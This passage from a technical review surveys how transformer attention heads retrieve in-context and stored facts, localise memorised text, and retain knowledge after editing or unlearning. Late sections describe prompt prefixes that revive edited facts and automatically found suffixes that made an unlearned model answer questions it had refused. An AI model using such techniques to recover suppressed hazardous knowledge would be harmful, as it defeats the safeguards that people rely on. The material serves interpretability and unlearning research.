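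| Type of head | Attention measured from | What raises the score |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval head (Wu and colleagues) | Each answer token as the model writes it | Largest weight on the same token in the needle |
| Query-focused retrieval head (Zhang and colleagues) | Tokens of the question | Total weight on the relevant passage |
| Contextual head (Zhu and colleagues) | Tokens of the response | Total weight on the relevant passage |

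In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, only 5 of the top 20 retrieval heads are also among the top 20 contextual heads. The two measures are still related, because two random sets of 20 from the model's 672 heads would share fewer than one head on average.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar split in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Only 8 of the top 32 query-focused heads were also among the top 32 by the copying rule. Masking the 32 query-focused heads made the model fail the needle test almost completely, while masking the 32 chosen by the copying rule did much less damage. This result is surprising because the copying rule was designed around the needle test, while the query-focused heads were selected using 70 questions about long chat histories. One possible explanation is that some heads locate the passage while the model reads the question, and the heads that copy it later depend on them.

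The heads that retrieve also change from one token to the next. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied the copying rule separately to each token of the answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, an average of 13 heads qualified for each token, but 238 of the model's 1,024 heads qualified at least once, some of them probably by accident. Of the heads that qualified for either of two consecutive tokens, only about 28% qualified for both.

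Lin and colleagues then ran each step once to see which heads qualified, masked those heads and ran the step again. This hurt retrieval far more than masking an equal number of heads chosen for their average scores. When they masked some of the qualifying heads, others began to qualify in their place, including several from the top 20 by average score, but accuracy still fell to zero by the time they had masked 20.

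This comparison favours the heads chosen at each step, because the researchers pick them after seeing that they attend to the right token. It still shows that a fixed list leaves out heads that matter for particular tokens.

### Finding a passage and using it

Contextual heads strongly affect whether a model uses a document. Zhu and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct questions from Google searches, each with 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer. The model answered 59% correctly. When they increased the top 20 contextual heads' attention to the right document, accuracy rose to 91.6%, higher than the 84.7% it scored when the prompt contained only that document. Doing the same with up to 20 random heads improved accuracy by less than 0.3%. The researchers had to specify which document was relevant, so the gain shows that these heads can help the model use a document once it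 has been identified, but not that they can reliably find it.

Reducing the same heads' attention to the right document cut accuracy to 32.0%. Without that document in the prompt, the model scored 27.6%, and those correct answers must come from parametric recall or from plausible answers in the other documents. Reducing attention to the document therefore removed most of the benefit of in-context retrieval but left the model able to answer the questions it could answer without the document.

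A model can also fail even when its retrieval heads attend to roughly the right place. In *DYSCO*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B a list of links between nodes and asked it to follow a path. Each node on the path had only one outgoing link, so each step only required finding the right entry in the list. As the list grew to 32,000 tokens, accuracy on a single step fell from over 90% to about 20%. The query-focused heads still ranked the correct link among the top 5% at most steps, but their attention to it fell sharply, so relatively little of its content reached the output.

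The DySCO method strengthens this signal without retraining. Before the model generates each token, DySCO averages the attention of the query-focused heads and selects the tokens that receive the most. It then adds $\log\beta$ to the match scores of those tokens in every head, which multiplies their weights by $\beta$ before softmax rescales the total to one. If $\beta=2$ and the selected tokens have a tenth of a head's attention, their share rises to $0.2/1.1$, or about 18%.

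DySCO raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on 16,000-token path problems from 19% to 33%, while a version that selected tokens with random heads reached only 20%. This supports the idea that query-focused heads carry information that most other heads lack. The advantage over random heads was smaller on LongBench v2, a set of realistic long-text questions. DySCO raised the score from 43.4 to 51.2, and random heads raised it to 47.0, nearly half of the gain. At 32,000 tokens, Qwen3-8B solved only 2% of the path problems even with DySCO.

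### Preplan positions and anchor tokens

The needle test requires a model to retrieve one passage, but a model that reasons in writing has to refer back to its own text repeatedly. Li and colleagues (October 2025) propose that these references follow a pattern in which the model writes an anchor token at or soon after a preplan position.

They find preplan positions, where local heads look further back, with windowed average attention distance (WAAD):

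$$\text{WAAD}_i=\sum_{j\le i}\bar a^{\,\text{loc}}_{ij}\,\min(i-j,\,W)$$

Here $\bar a^{\,\text{loc}}_{ij}$ is the attention from position $i$ to position $j$, averaged over the local heads. Any distance above $W$, which the paper sets to 10, counts as $W$. Suppose the local heads put 0.5 of their attention on the previous token, 0.3 on the one before that and 0.2 on a token 50 back. WAAD is then $0.5+0.6+2=3.1$, compared with 11.1 without the cap. The cap limits the influence of attention sinks but doesn't remove it, because putting 0.2 of the attention on the first token could also contribute as much as 2.

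The measure for anchor tokens, future attention influence (FAI), is the average attention that a token receives from later positions:

$$\text{FAI}_j=\frac{1}{|\mathcal T(j)|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal T(j)}\bar a^{\,\text{glob}}_{ij}$$

This time the average is over the global heads, and $\mathcal T(j)$ is a set of later positions in the response. When training with FAI, Li and colleagues counted positions from 10 to 100 tokens after $j$, which leaves out the text immediately after $j$.

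On maths problems, 52.5% of FAI peaks coincided with or followed a WAAD peak, compared with 36.9% expected by chance, so the pattern is only a tendency. On a mixed set of knowledge questions, the figure was 49.0%, with the same chance level. Li and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of attention are less closely timed on these questions because the answers draw on scattered pieces of evidence.

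WAAD peaks also came at tokens where the model was more uncertain about what to write, so attention distance may not add anything to a direct measure of uncertainty. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two as ways of choosing when to steer a model towards safer or more helpful responses, and found that uncertainty was more reliable. Its version of WAAD was not quite the same as Li and colleagues', because it had to use the previous token's attention when the next token didn't exist yet.

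Training experiments by Li and colleagues provide some evidence that the measures identify important tokens. When they gave extra weight to the 40% of tokens that ranked highest on the combined measures, Qwen3-8B-Base had an average maths score of 43.2, compared with 39.6 for random tokens and 32.5 for the lowest-ranked 40%.

In a more direct test on 70 maths problems, Li and colleagues replaced a token with one of the model's other likely choices and let the model continue from there. They then measured the overlap between the new continuation and the original, as the fraction of content words in either that appeared in both. The average overlap was 0.534 after changes to high-FAI tokens and 0.631 after changes to low-FAI tokens. In 87.14% of trials, the high-FAI change altered the later text more.

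One of the problems asks how much a man spends on yogurt over 30 days. The model's original response begins "To determine how much". Replacing "much" with "many" led the model to count packs of yogurt instead of working out the price of one, though it reached the same answer. Replacing it with "long" led the model to calculate how many days of yogurt $50 would buy, which the problem didn't ask. Changing "over 30 days" to "in 30 days" left the rest of the response the same.

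The example also shows why the test can't separate the effect of attention from the effect of a change in meaning. "How long" and "how much" are different questions, so any model that processed the new words correctly would continue differently. The change could reach later text through local heads as well as global ones. To isolate the global heads, researchers would have to keep the word "much" and block only the attention from later positions back to it. Li and colleagues caution that attention maps are not a complete causal account of reasoning.

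The test also involves reasoning with numbers from the prompt and intermediate results from the response. A model might need anchor tokens to keep track of such a calculation but not to recall a person's address from its weights.

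## How does attention retrieve a fact stored in the weights?

In parametric recall, the answer isn't in the prompt, so a retrieval head can't copy it. Attention heads still have to move information about the subject to the last position, where the model predicts the answer.

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) studies how models complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the correct next token is "Apple". It describes three steps. Early feed-forward (MLP) blocks add information about Beats Music to the vector at "Music", the subject's last token. Information about the relation (here, ownership) reaches the final position, "by". Attention heads in the upper layers then read from "Music" and write "Apple" to the final position.

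The evidence comes from two older models, a version of GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers) and GPT-J (6 billion parameters, 28 layers). Geva and colleagues took queries from CounterFact, a dataset of simple factual statements, and kept only those that each model answered correctly (1,209 for GPT-2 and 1,199 for GPT-J), so their account covers only successful recall.

### Attention knockout

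To find out when information reaches the final position, the researchers used attention knockout, which blocks chosen attention edges and measures how much the probability of the answer falls. To stop "by" from attending to "Music" in a given layer, they set the match score between the two positions to minus infinity in every head of that layer.

Blocking attention in a single layer can miss an important connection, because the information may already have passed through in an earlier layer. Geva and colleagues therefore blocked a window of consecutive layers, nine in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J, and moved the window through the network. When they blocked the relation's tokens in only one layer at a time in GPT-2, they found no significant effect, perhaps because the model processes the relation over several layers.

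Blocking the final position's attention to the subject's tokens lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%, with the largest losses in the middle and upper layers. Blocking its attention to the other tokens, which express the relation, lowered the probability by 35% to 45%. This effect peaked in earlier layers, even in sentences that name the subject after the relation. Within the subject, the last token mattered most. In GPT-2, the prediction usually stayed the same if the final position could still attend to that token.

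Part of the 60% probably comes from an attention sink. "Beats" is the first token of the example, and blocking the first token hurts these models whatever the word is. When Geva and colleagues left the first position unblocked, the largest loss from blocking the subject was 40%. The two peaks stayed in the same order, so the order of the steps is better established than the size of the effect.

The same intervention has a very different effect when the model retrieves a fact from the prompt. *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (2026) applied it to Qwen2.5-1.5B with a prompt that contained the name of the user's dog, Pepper. Blocking attention from the answer position to "dog" in the question did not reduce the benefit of having the name in the prompt. Blocking attention to "Pepper" removed 59% of that benefit, and only when the block covered the last five layers. The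 rest came through other tokens. The model therefore retrieves a fact in the prompt by attending to the answer rather than to the subject, as it does in parametric recall.

### How the subject's vector gathers facts

Multiplying a vector from the middle of a network by the model's output matrix, as if it came from the last layer, shows which tokens the vector makes most likely. Geva and colleagues did this with the vector at the subject's last token. For "Iron Man", the highest-scoring tokens in layer 40 of GPT-2 included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark".

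The attributes rate is the share of the 50 highest-scoring tokens, excluding common words, that appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. At the subject's last token, the rate rose to nearly 50% in the upper layers. The average of the subject's raw token embeddings scored 4.1% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J, so most of the information comes from later processing.

Zeroing the output of ten consecutive blocks at the subject's last token tests where the subject's attributes come from. In GPT-2, zeroing early feed-forward blocks cut the attributes rate by about 88%, while zeroing attention blocks cut it by less than 30%. For Beats Music, a hidden unit in the feed-forward block of layer 20 adds a vector favoring "Apple", "iPod", "iOS" and "Technologies".

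The attributes rate is a loose measure of knowledge. The Wikipedia lists contain over 1,000 tokens per subject on average, and a word such as "software" counts as an attribute even though it isn't a particular fact. The 88% loss therefore measures subject-related words rather than correct answers. Reading intermediate vectors through the output matrix is also approximate, especially in early layers.

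"Music" comes before "is owned by", and a transformer cannot use later tokens. The vector at "Music" must therefore be the same whether the rest of the sentence is about the owner or the founder, so it has to carry information useful for both.

### How attention extracts the answer

Geva and colleagues then looked for the point at which the model picks out one attribute. They converted each attention block's output at the final position into vocabulary scores and counted an extraction event when the top token matched the model's prediction.

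In GPT-2, at least one attention block produced such an event for 68.2% of queries, compared with 31.3% for feed-forward blocks. In GPT-J, the figures were 76.7% and 41%. Attention produces the answer more often, but feed-forward blocks at the final position can also produce it.

Attention can pick out the answer even when it isn't the subject's most prominent association. At the extraction events in GPT-2, the answer ranked about 1,000th of roughly 50,000 tokens on average in the subject's vector, and first in the output of the attention block. Blocking attention to the subject reduced the share of queries with an extraction event from 68.2% to 30.2%. Replacing the subject's vectors with versions from early layers reduced that share by up to half, so extraction depends on the earlier enrichment.

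### Facts in a head's own weights

A head can also hold part of a fact in its value and output projections. If $E$ is the matrix of token embeddings, with one row per token, then

$$G=E\,W_VW_O\,E^\top$$

gives a score for every pair of tokens. Row $t$ shows which tokens the head would promote if it read the plain embedding of token $t$. Geva and colleagues checked whether the answer was among the ten highest-scoring tokens in the row for any of the subject's tokens. At least one head met this condition in 30.2% of extraction events in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J.

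One head in layer 37 of GPT-2 maps "iPod" to "Apple". Such mappings involved 150 of the model's 1,200 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45. Seven heads each extracted the answer for at least a tenth of the queries, and their weights hold hundreds of such pairs, including Chicago with Illinois and Finland with Finnish.

Some of these pairs are generalisations about names. For the Dutch theologian Philippus van Limborch, the relevant head maps "van" to "Amsterdam". It would presumably promote the same answer for other people with "van" in their names, so weakening this mapping to protect one person's details could change the model's guesses about many others. The matrix $G$ is an approximation, because a real head reads the enriched vector at the subject rather than the plain embedding.

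If a head holds the link between "iPod" and "Apple", changing its query or key projection may stop it from attending to "iPod", but the link survives in the value and output matrices. In *Memory Retrieval in Transformers*, Dinh, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested how separable the roles of keys and values are in models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. They paired CounterFact prompts of equal token length and replaced the keys or values from one prompt with those from the other. With the wrong keys, the models answered only about 30% to 40% of the queries correctly, although the values were intact. When the values were replaced instead, the models gave the other prompt's answer in 50% to 90% of cases, depending on the model.

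This supports the idea that a model can lose access to content that is still available. It doesn't show that the value projections store the facts, because values computed from a prompt about another subject already carry that subject's identity, and by the later layers they may also carry whatever the feed-forward blocks have added.

### Adding up partial evidence

In theory, heads could select attributes with perfect precision. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) constructs a model without feed-forward blocks in which the subject's vector holds all its attributes and each relation has its own head. Each head attends to the subject if the prompt specifies that head's relation, and otherwise attends to its own position. In the paper's second construction, attention is uniform and a feed-forward block selects the attribute, so the transformer architecture doesn't require either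 solution.

Real heads appear to be much less selective. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) mainly studied Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, using 106 prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". They multiplied each attention edge's contribution by the output matrix to see how much the edge added to each token's logit, then totalled these amounts separately for the subject's tokens and the relation's tokens.

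They call a head a subject head for a given relation if the subject's tokens contribute, on average, more than ten times as much to the correct answer as the relation's tokens do. A relation head has the opposite imbalance, and a mixed head falls in between. Together with the feed-forward blocks, these heads account for the answer's logit roughly as follows:

| Component | What it promotes in the Colosseum example | Share of the answer's logit |
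|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | Facts about the Colosseum, such as Italy and Rome | 18% |
| Relation heads | Countries in general | 24% |
| Mixed heads | Both kinds of token | 27% |
| Feed-forward blocks | Countries in general | 30% |

The shares are averages over all the prompts, and Chughtai and colleagues left out several components that lowered the answer's score.

Subject and relation information can together produce a confident answer when neither is enough alone. Suppose that subject information adds 3 to the logits of both "Italy" and "Rome", and relation information adds 2 to those of both "Italy" and "Spain". The totals are 5 for Italy, 3 for Rome and 2 for Spain. If these are the only candidates, Italy gets a probability of about 84%. With only the subject's contribution, Italy ties with Rome at about 49% each, and with only the relation's contribution, it ties with Spain at about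 47% each.

This arrangement can work when some heads promote attributes irrelevant to the prompt. For example, one subject head promotes "basketball" even when the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Chughtai and colleagues found only a handful of cases in which a subject head's attention shifted with the relation in an interpretable way, all involving countries. These findings can still fit the view that the final position uses the relation to query the subject for one attribute, because an extraction event depends on the output of a whole attention block. That output is the sum of many heads, so the answer can rank first in it even if no single head ranks the answer first.

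Each component's importance also varies by relation. Removing the subject heads' direct contribution to the logits raised the model's loss by 17% for questions about an athlete's sport and by 250% for those about a landmark's country. For relation heads, the increase ranged from 11% for a food's main nutrient to 710% for a landmark's country. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that a relation's specificity predicts how concentrated its features are in individual heads. A head-level intervention that works for one kind of fact may therefore do little for another.

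If no information about the Colosseum reached the final position, the relation heads and feed-forward blocks would still promote Italy, but only as one country among many. In that sense, the model retrieves the fact through the subject and uses the relation to narrow the choices. But blocking the attention edges from the final position to the subject may not stop all information about the subject from getting there.

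In the larger Pythia-6.9b, Chughtai and colleagues found a head that promotes "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham while reading only from the relation's tokens. Earlier heads had copied information about the player to the word "sport". When the researchers blocked attention from the relation's tokens to the subject, the head promoted the same sports for every player. A knockout applied only at the final position would have missed this route.

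### What newer models change

Later work confirms the broad outline. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) finds activity at the same two sites in every language model it tests, first at the subject's tokens in early layers and then at the last position in middle and late layers. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) measures the attention contribution from the subject to the last position in Llama-3-8B. The contribution was large in the middle layers both when the model recalled a correct fact and when it gave a wrong answer based on an association with the subject. A large contribution therefore indicates that the model is using the subject, but not whether its answer is true.

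The roles of attention and feed-forward blocks are less certain. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) compared 17 models, using 100 facts for each. They added noise to the subject's embedding and then restored the output of single blocks at the subject's last token. In GPT and Llama models, restoring early feed-forward blocks generally helped most. In models based on Qwen2.5, restoring early attention blocks had a large effect.

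Two further tests on Qwen2.5-1.5B gave conflicting results about how necessary these attention blocks are. In the first, keeping the most influential attention block corrupted while restoring the subject's vector reduced the recovery by only 8%, compared with 84% for the most influential feed-forward block. In the second, zeroing five consecutive early attention blocks did substantial damage. Choe and colleagues consider the zeroing test more reliable and conclude that Qwen models store a substantial portion of their facts in early attention layers.

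Early attention also combines the tokens of a name at its last position, which may explain the result instead. Without this step, the feed-forward blocks would receive "Music" but not "Beats", so zeroing early attention could destroy recall even if those blocks held every fact. Llama-3.2-3B also depended on early attention in the zeroing test, so the pattern isn't unique to Qwen.

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, asked which layers have to process the subject. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on 2,000 CounterFact prompts each, freezing the subject's vector at one layer and reusing it in all later layers. On average, the model could still answer correctly when the vector was frozen as early as layer 4.6 of 32 in Llama and layer 8.0 of 36 in Qwen, so the subject needs no further processing after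 the early layers.

They then looked for layers that the subject could skip. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they fed some layers the activations for Bill Gates and checked whether the model still answered "German". The shortest routes they found had about six steps in Llama and eight in Qwen, counting the embedding as a step, and 79% of the Qwen routes skipped at least one layer. In about half of the Llama cases, a layer along the route also had to send information to later positions, so extraction can begin before the subject's vector is complete.

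For more than 80% of the facts in each model, the search also found a second route, usually longer and ending deeper in the network. Hochman and colleagues conclude that it is misleading to describe a fact as stored in specific feed-forward layers. Their method tests whole layers, so it doesn't rule out that feed-forward blocks across several layers account for most of the recall. They also note that the model may not use the second routes in normal processing, since the intervention forces it to use them. But even an unused route could matter for unlearning if training disables only the usual one.

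### Blocking recall without erasing the fact

Suppose an unlearning method trains the upper attention layers until they no longer copy information from "Music" to "by". The model may stop answering "Apple", but the fact is suppressed rather than removed, because the early feed-forward blocks still add the same information to "Music". If the question is worded differently, other heads could copy that information from "Music", or it could pass through an intermediate token, as in Pythia-6.9b.

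Models can fail to recall facts stored in their weights even without unlearning. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) estimates that the strongest models encode over 95% of the facts in its benchmark, and finds that their errors come mainly from failed recall. It also finds that letting a model reason before answering can improve recall. A wrong answer after unlearning is therefore weak evidence that the fact has been removed from the weights, especially if the model had to answer without reasoning first.

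Cutting the connection can also remove too much. Questions about the company all depend on the vector at "Music", so blocking all attention to it would make the founder as hard to recall as the owner. Targeting particular heads would be more selective, but if a subject head promotes the same attribute regardless of the question, changing it gives little control over which questions are affected. Changing the early feed-forward blocks might reach the stored information more directly, although evidence from Llama and Qwen suggests that the change would have to cover several layers.

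### How far back the extracting heads look

None of these steps requires a head that is global by distance. If each word of "Beats Music is owned by" is one token, the final position is only three tokens after "Music". In "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", the subject ends just before the final token. A head that extracts facts from such short prompts would attend only a short distance back and could easily fall in the local group.

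The same head might attend much further back in a long document that names the company once and has a question about it several pages later. So neither a high mean distance nor a high score on the needle test identifies the heads that produce the answer "Apple".

In some newer architectures, many layers have no attention edges between individual tokens to block. Qwen3.5-2B, the second model in *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory*, contains Gated DeltaNet blocks, which compress all past tokens into a single running state. Researchers can still replace the vector at a chosen position, but they cannot use attention knockout in those blocks to separate the information that came from "Music" from the information that came from the rest of the sentence.

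## Can memorised or sensitive text be traced to particular heads?

A model that has memorised a paragraph can continue it word for word from its opening, which is a form of parametric recall. Researchers have tried to trace this recall to individual heads, but their answers depend heavily on the tool they use.

### What the tracing tools measure

The simplest tool is a map of a head's attention weights, but researchers disagree about whether these weights explain anything. In 2019, Jain and Wallace found that attention weights in text classifiers built on recurrent networks often agreed poorly with gradient-based measures of which words mattered. They could also often substitute very different weights and get almost the same prediction.

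Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen the substitute weights separately for each example, without requiring that any trained model produce them. Bastings and Filippova argued in 2020 that anyone who wants to know which input words mattered should use methods designed for that purpose. In 2026, Dinh and colleagues still described the question as debated.

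Value vectors help explain how different attention weights can give the same output. Suppose a head puts 0.8 of its attention on one token and 0.1 on another, and both tokens have the same transformed value $v$. Swapping the two weights changes the attention map, but the two tokens together still contribute $0.9v$. If the second token's value is $-v$ instead, the same swap changes their contribution from $0.7v$ to $-0.7v$. The weights are the same in both cases, so they can't show on their own whether the swap changes the output.

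Gradient attribution estimates how much the loss would change if a weight or activation changed very slightly. It takes little compute because one backward pass scores every component of the model. But the effect of a tiny change may not predict the effect of removing the component.

Direct logit attribution measures how much a head's output raises the score of a particular token:

$$\text{DLA}_h(t)=o_h\cdot w_t$$

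Here $o_h$ is what head $h$ writes to the final position and $w_t$ is the column of the model's output matrix for token $t$. Comparing the right token with a plausible wrong one is useful because a head that adds 3 to the logits of both "Paris" and "London" doesn't change which of them is more likely. The method counts only what a head writes directly, so an early head that helps the model recognise a passage could be essential and still score zero.

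Activation patching tests whether a head's output has a causal effect on a memorised answer. Researchers run the model on a prompt that produces the answer and on an altered prompt that doesn't, then copy the head's output from one run into the other. Copying it into the altered run tests whether it can restore the answer, while copying in the opposite direction tests whether the answer depends on it.

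Disrupting a head and restoring it can give conflicting evidence about whether it matters. If either of two heads is enough to produce the answer, disrupting one won't break it, but restoring one will bring it back. If the answer needs both heads, disrupting one breaks it, but restoring one isn't enough. Attention knockout only disrupts, so it can miss a head that has a substitute.

A convincing trace therefore needs an intervention in both directions. It also needs a control that applies the same intervention to an equal number of random heads, preferably in the same layers, and a check that the model still handles unrelated text. Controls are especially important for verbatim recall, because the usual test requires an exact match over 32 or 50 tokens. If general damage leaves the model with a 95% chance of getting each token right, its chance of getting 50 in a row is about 8%.

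### Memorised paragraphs

Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, searched for memorised text in GPT-Neo 125M, a small open model with 144 heads. They found 442 paragraphs for which the model reproduced the second 50 tokens exactly when given the first 50. Gradients for these paragraphs were more concentrated in the lower layers than gradients for other text. The value matrix of head 2 in layer 1 (counting from zero) stood out.

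This head attends mostly to rare words. Its attention to a token correlated at −0.97 with the token's frequency in the training data. Rare words also mattered for recall. In one paragraph, replacing the word "email", about 20 tokens before the end of the opening, cut the number of correct tokens by 45. Stoehr and colleagues suggest that the model may use a paragraph's rare words as a signature to look it up.

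To test the gradient scores, they fine-tuned only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients, trying to disrupt memorised paragraphs without changing the model's continuations of other text. This worked better than fine-tuning all the weights, while fine-tuning a random 0.1% failed. The random 0.1% is a good control, but the high-gradient weights could come from anywhere in the model, so the experiment doesn't isolate head 2. Activation patching in both directions pointed to other components.

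Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) later found a stronger single-head effect in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*. In Pythia models with up to 1 billion parameters, they could stop memorised output by intervening on one attention head in the lower layers.

Eichin and colleagues also ranked individual parameters by how much each had helped the model learn the memorised sequences, then set the highest-ranked ones to zero. In Pythia-1B, removing a tiny fraction of the parameters stopped the model from reproducing the sequences, while the loss on control text changed by less than 0.1. Most of the removed parameters were in attention layers, even though the signs of memorisation during training were strongest in the feed-forward blocks. This may be because the early head helps the model recognise a passage whose text is stored elsewhere. The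 researchers used only 64 memorised sequences, and they tested the removals on the same sequences they had used to choose the parameters.

Evidence from whole layers points to the later layers instead. Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025), in *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*, bypassed attention in one layer at a time by making every position attend only to itself. They tested six GPT-Neo and Pythia models with 1.3 to 12 billion parameters. In GPT-Neo 1.3B, bypassing a layer in the last quarter of the network often greatly reduced memorised output with little effect on general benchmarks. The effect was weaker in larger models.

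Bypassing an early layer also stopped memorised output, but the model could no longer write coherent text. The method can't detect an important early head because bypassing the whole layer does too much other damage. Recall may well depend on both early heads that process the opening and late heads that help produce the continuation. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) summarises related work by Huang, Yang and Potts, who found that certain tokens in the opening of a memorised paragraph trigger parts of the continuation and the model's general language ability fills the gaps, so the paragraph has no single location in the model.

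Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, provide the most informative random control. They trained an on/off switch for each head to find heads that the model could lose without getting worse at predicting WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then removed these heads and tested whether the model could still reproduce 20,000 memorised sequences, each with a 32-token opening and a 32-token continuation.

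| Model | Heads removed | WikiText perplexity (lower is better) | Sequences still reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | None | 7.56 | 20,000 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 396 redundant heads | 7.32 | 2,875 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 396 random heads | 18.30 | 4,326 |
| Pythia-6.9B | None | 6.90 | 20,000 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 374 redundant heads | 6.73 | 3,500 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 374 random heads | 17.20 | 4,751 |

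Removing random heads also stopped most of the memorised output, but it badly damaged the model's general predictions. Without the perplexity results, either set of heads could be mistaken for the location of the memorised text. When Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro used a different benchmark to choose redundant heads, they got a different set, and removing it also reduced memorised output. They conclude that memorisation is spread across the attention layers.

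In GPT-2 XL, removing 729 redundant heads cut the number of reproduced sequences by 91.5%. The random control for this model is less reliable, because the paper reports identical counts for removing 729 and 558 random heads, which looks like a copying error.

Removing redundant heads made the models' predictions much less confident on memorised text. In Pythia-2.8B, the average gap between the two highest logits fell from 8.79 to 3.60 on memorised sequences, but only from 2.01 to 1.86 on other sequences. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro caution that their explanation for this is correlational. They also tested each set of redundant heads only on the benchmark used to select it, so it is unclear how much removing the heads harms performance on other kinds of text.

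Dinh and colleagues studied the words that heads use to find a memorised passage. They gave models 512-token extracts from public-domain books and kept those that the models continued exactly. Then they set the keys of characteristic words, such as "dormouse" in *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, to zero in one to four heads per model, or in every head for OLMo 2 13B. This reduced verbatim recall more than doing the same to random words in most models, but not in the two Llama 2 models.

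This control varies only the words, so it supports the importance of the words but doesn't test the choice of heads. The affected words can still receive attention, because a key of zero gives a match score of zero, not minus infinity.

### Facts that return after editing or unlearning

Knowledge editing replaces one fact in a model with another. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) examines "superficial" edits, after which a model gives the new answer to an ordinary question but returns to the old answer when the prompt has a certain prefix. The prefix was a Wikipedia summary of the old answer, the old answer repeated several times, or a question containing it. For example, after an edit that changed Tim Cook's employer to the BBC, the prompt repeated "Apple" ten times before "Tim Cook is employed by".

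Llama-3-8B-Instruct returned to the old answer in 72.5% of cases when given the Wikipedia prefix after an AlphaEdit edit, although every edit had passed the standard test. This figure overstates how often edits fail in general, because the researchers kept only prompts that had already worked against at least one of three other editing methods.

They then patched activations from the prefixed run into the ordinary run. Patching the last position in late layers made the old answer more likely than the new one. To find the heads involved, they decoded each head's output separately into token probabilities, a method related to direct logit attribution. They zeroed the output of every head that gave the old answer a probability above 0.1. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct edited with the ROME method, this lowered the old answer's final probability from 57.2% to 35.6% and raised the new answer's from 16.5%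 to 20.7%. Across three models and two editing methods, the old answer's probability fell by 16 to 25 percentage points.

Next, Xie and colleagues looked inside these heads. Singular value decomposition splits a head's output matrix into fixed directions, so that the head's output is

$$z=\sum_i\lambda_i u_i$$

where each $u_i$ is a direction (a left singular vector) and $\lambda_i$ is how strongly the current input makes the head write along it. The researchers selected the directions that contributed most to the old answer. In one late head, the top 5% of directions were enough to place the old answer among the five likeliest tokens in 64% of cases, compared with 5% for the new answer. This contrast is partly built in, because the selection favoured the old answer. Removing the top 5% of directions from the selected heads lowered the old answer's final probability by 5 to 9 points, depending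 on the model and editing method.

These experiments show that late heads help produce the old answer, but not that they store it. Every prefix contains or describes the old answer, so the heads could be copying "Apple" from the prompt (in-context retrieval). The experiments also compare against the intact model rather than against an equal number of random heads or directions.

The unlearning experiment is smaller, but copying is a less plausible explanation for its results. Xie and colleagues used gradient ascent to make Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct forget 50 targets, one at a time. They then searched automatically for suffixes that made the model answer questions it had refused, and found 50 successful prompts covering 26 targets. Some late heads again promoted the original answer. Removing the top 5% of directions in these heads lowered the answer's probability from 54.0% to 35.1%, and removing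 the top 10% lowered it to 29.0%.

The suffixes were not built around the answer, so it more plausibly came from the model's parameters here, and the knowledge had clearly survived unlearning somewhere in the model. But again there was no random comparison, and the late heads may have been passing on information from earlier layers.

### Heads sensitive to hazardous knowledge

Some researchers use head selection to guide unlearning itself. Tian and Zhou, in *A Robust Unlearning Method with Adaptive Knowledge Guidance and Memory Preservation*, introduce a method named ALMPU, which combines RMU with extra perturbations at selected heads. To choose them, it freezes the model and multiplies each head's output $z$ by trainable factors:

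$$z\leftarrow(1+A)\odot z$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that each number in $z$ has its own factor. Training adjusts $A$ to improve predictions on hazardous biology text, with a penalty that keeps most factors near zero. ALMPU then scores each head by the length of its vector $A$ and selects the heads with the highest scores. In Zephyr-7B, many of the highest scores were in layers 5 to 9.

A high score means that rescaling the head helps the model predict this text. But the head might handle technical vocabulary or scientific prose in general, and the selection step includes no comparison with harmless biology text to rule this out.

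Tian and Zhou did compare their selected heads with random ones. They report the error rate on WMDP's biology questions, where a higher figure means more successful unlearning and guessing would give 75%:

| Heads perturbed | After unlearning | After fine-tuning on 50 forget-set examples |
|---|---|---|
| Selected by ALMPU | 70.1% | 42.2% |
| Random 25% | 69.2% | 38.2% |
| All | 63.9% | 43.1% |

Choosing heads carefully made almost no difference to the initial result. The 0.9-point gap is smaller than the sampling error on a test of roughly 1,270 questions. After fine-tuning, perturbing the selected heads worked somewhat better than perturbing the random quarter, but perturbing all heads worked slightly better still. This is weak evidence that the hazardous knowledge depends on the selected heads in particular.

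### Recognising forgotten examples from attention

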